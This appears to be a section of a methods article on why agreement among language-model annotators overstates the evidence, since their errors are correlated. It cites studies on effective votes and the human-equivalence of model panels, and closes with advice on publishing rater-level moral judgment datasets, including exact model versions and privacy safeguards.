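effective votes = models / (1 + (models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

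Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the formula that gives 2.18, adding more models with the same average correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten models is equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Pairs of models that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore made errors less correlated, but not independent.

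Both studies count errors against a correct answer, which isn't available for contested moral questions. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead measured how well a panel reproduces the split of opinion among people. If researchers estimate that split from randomly chosen people, the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of people, so Li and colleagues could calculate how many people would give the same error as 32 models. The answer was about 1.5 for the toxicity of online comments, where at least 50 people had judged each comment, and between 2.3 and 3.75 for three tasks about drawing inferences from sentences.

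Reordering the answer options changed some labels but didn't make the models independent. In 86 of 91 comparisons, their errors remained more alike than they would have been if the same number of labels had changed independently.

In the inference tasks, each model gave one label per item, so those results don't show how well a model could estimate the percentages directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that evaluating such estimates only by the amount of disagreement they predict can miss a reversed majority. If 20% of people would say yes and a model predicts 80%, the variance is 0.16 in both cases.

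*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used the median of five language models' ratings to measure how much moral concerns such as care and purity matter in various stories. The paper argues that the models differ too much to be jointly biased, but five raters can differ widely and still all be too lenient about the same thing, and a median won't remove an error that most of them share. The paper's comparison with human raters, who broadly agreed with the median, is better evidence against shared bias.

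A panel of models may still help researchers decide which texts need more human labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people. Researchers could send texts that divide the models to extra human raters to find out whether opinion is divided or just unstable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against relying on model labels at all where disagreement among human experts is meaningful, which would rule out using them for many contested moral questions.

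### What to publish

Other researchers can redo the split only if a dataset contains one row for every label, including repeats:

| Rater | Item | Wording | Sitting | Date and time | Position in sitting | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R17 | Bedside lie | A | 1 | 12 January, 09:40 | 4 | 6 |
| R17 | Bedside lie | A | 2 | 9 June, 18:15 | 11 | 4 |
| R17 | Bedside lie | B | 3 | 20 November, 12:05 | 7 | 4 |
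| R22 | Bedside lie | A | 1 | 14 January, 20:30 | 9 | 3 |

Without a column identifying the rater, nobody can tell a rater's severity from noise. Without timestamps, nobody can tell a repeat label given after five minutes from one given after five months, or check whether raters became harsher together after a scandal. Keeping only each person's latest label, or an average, discards the information about occasion noise.

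The wording column should point to the full text of the item, the instructions and the answer options, so that others can distinguish the effects of new wording from the effects of time.

The documentation should also explain how the researchers chose the repeated items and how many raters did not return. The dataset should include raters' reasons, their answers about assumed facts and any separate measures of their values, so that others can test whether a lasting difference is moral. Chew and colleagues expect repeated judgments, items shared between raters and information about the raters to add only modestly to the cost.

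When the rater is a language model, the rater column needs to give the exact version, and the publisher should list the full prompt, temperature and date of every run. A provider can change a model without changing its name, so two runs a month apart may come from different raters.

Moral opinions are sensitive, and someone might identify R17 from their age, home town and the exact times they worked. Publishing age bands instead of ages and weeks instead of exact times would reduce that risk. If the sitting numbers and positions remain, other researchers could still separate level noise, the stable pattern and occasion noise.
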